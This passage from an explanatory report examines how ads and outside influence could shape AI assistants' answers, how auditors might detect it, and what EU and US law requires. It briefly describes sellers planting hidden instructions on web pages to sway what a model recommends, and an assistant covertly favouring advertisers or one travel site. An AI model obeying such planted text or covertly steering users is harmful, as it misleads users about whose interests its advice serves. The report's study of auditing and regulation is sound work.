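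| What the intervention changes | Example | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The product mentioned | The answer names one brand of treadmill | A search of the answers for brand names |
| The framing | Asked about tiredness, the assistant suggests a vitamin deficiency instead of changes in lifestyle | Comparable answers written without the intervention |
| What the user does next | The assistant looks for a hotel through one travel site and never consults another | An estimate of what the user would otherwise have done |
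| The user's preferences | The assistant favours the same brand in conversation after conversation | A study that follows users over time |

Counting brand names would miss the vitamin example, because a supplement manufacturer can benefit from an answer that names no brand. An auditor could count how often the assistant recommends taking a supplement, but would need to know how often a neutral assistant would do so. That baseline is hard to define because, as Qiu and Mei point out, models have their own biases and their answers vary with the wording of the question.

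An assistant's choice of tool can have a larger effect than how it words its answer. If it consults only one travel site, hotels that aren't listed there can't be recommended, and the user may never learn which site it used. An outside auditor would usually need the assistant's record of its tool calls to detect this.

Qiu and Mei also separate three causes that can produce the same answer. An advertiser may have paid, the platform may be favouring its own products, or an outside seller may have manipulated a page that the model read. They propose disclosure for the first, competition law for the second and better security for the third. So if a paired audit found more mentions of an advertiser, the researchers would still have to rule out a change on a third-party website before accusing OpenAI of selling its answers.

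### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to keep a public repository of the ads they show. For each ad, the repository must include the content, who paid, when the ad ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria for targeting it at particular groups. Approved researchers can request data from these companies to study certain risks. The Act also requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain the main factors behind their recommendations.

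The duties to keep an ad repository and give researchers access apply only after the European Commission has formally designated a service as very large, which requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's ad policies and its help page for users mention neither a designation nor a repository. Researchers can also use collections of ads that outsiders have compiled, such as the ChatGPT Ads Library that Zhang and colleagues cite.

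A repository would make audits like Lurie's much easier, but it wouldn't reveal bids or relevance scores. It might not include context hints either, because the Act requires the criteria used to target particular groups, and OpenAI tells advertisers that hints are not targeting rules. A researcher's request for data could in principle cover more.

The choice of ads for European users may also depend more on what advertisers write. OpenAI says that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so the system can't weigh a user's past chats against the advertiser's description.

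In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and it already applies to OpenAI and ChatGPT's advertisers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A false claim in an ad, or an ad that looks like independent advice, can therefore be illegal even if OpenAI's reviewers approve it. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, its public promise of answer independence could also be deceptive.

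This law is harder to apply to context hints because consumers don't see them. A false hint might lead ChatGPT to show a truthful ad to the wrong person, who wouldn't have read anything false.

The Act doesn't give researchers a right to data, and consumers can't sue under it. But the Commission can demand documents in an investigation. A competitor harmed by false advertising can also sue under the Lanham Act and may obtain internal records that way.

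Qiu and Mei consider it unclear whether the Commission's guidelines or the Digital Services Act cover influence that builds up over many conversations. Both are easier to apply to a single, identifiable ad.

For unpaid recommendations, search engines' own rules may matter more than the law. Google's spam policies for web search have long banned hidden text and cloaking (showing a search engine different content from what visitors see). A page with invisible instructions for a model, like some in the Bing camera experiment, would break the rule on hidden text, but a visible sales argument written to appeal to a model wouldn't break either rule. Google can remove a page only from its own results, so a seller that loses its place there may still reach people through an assistant that uses a different search engine.
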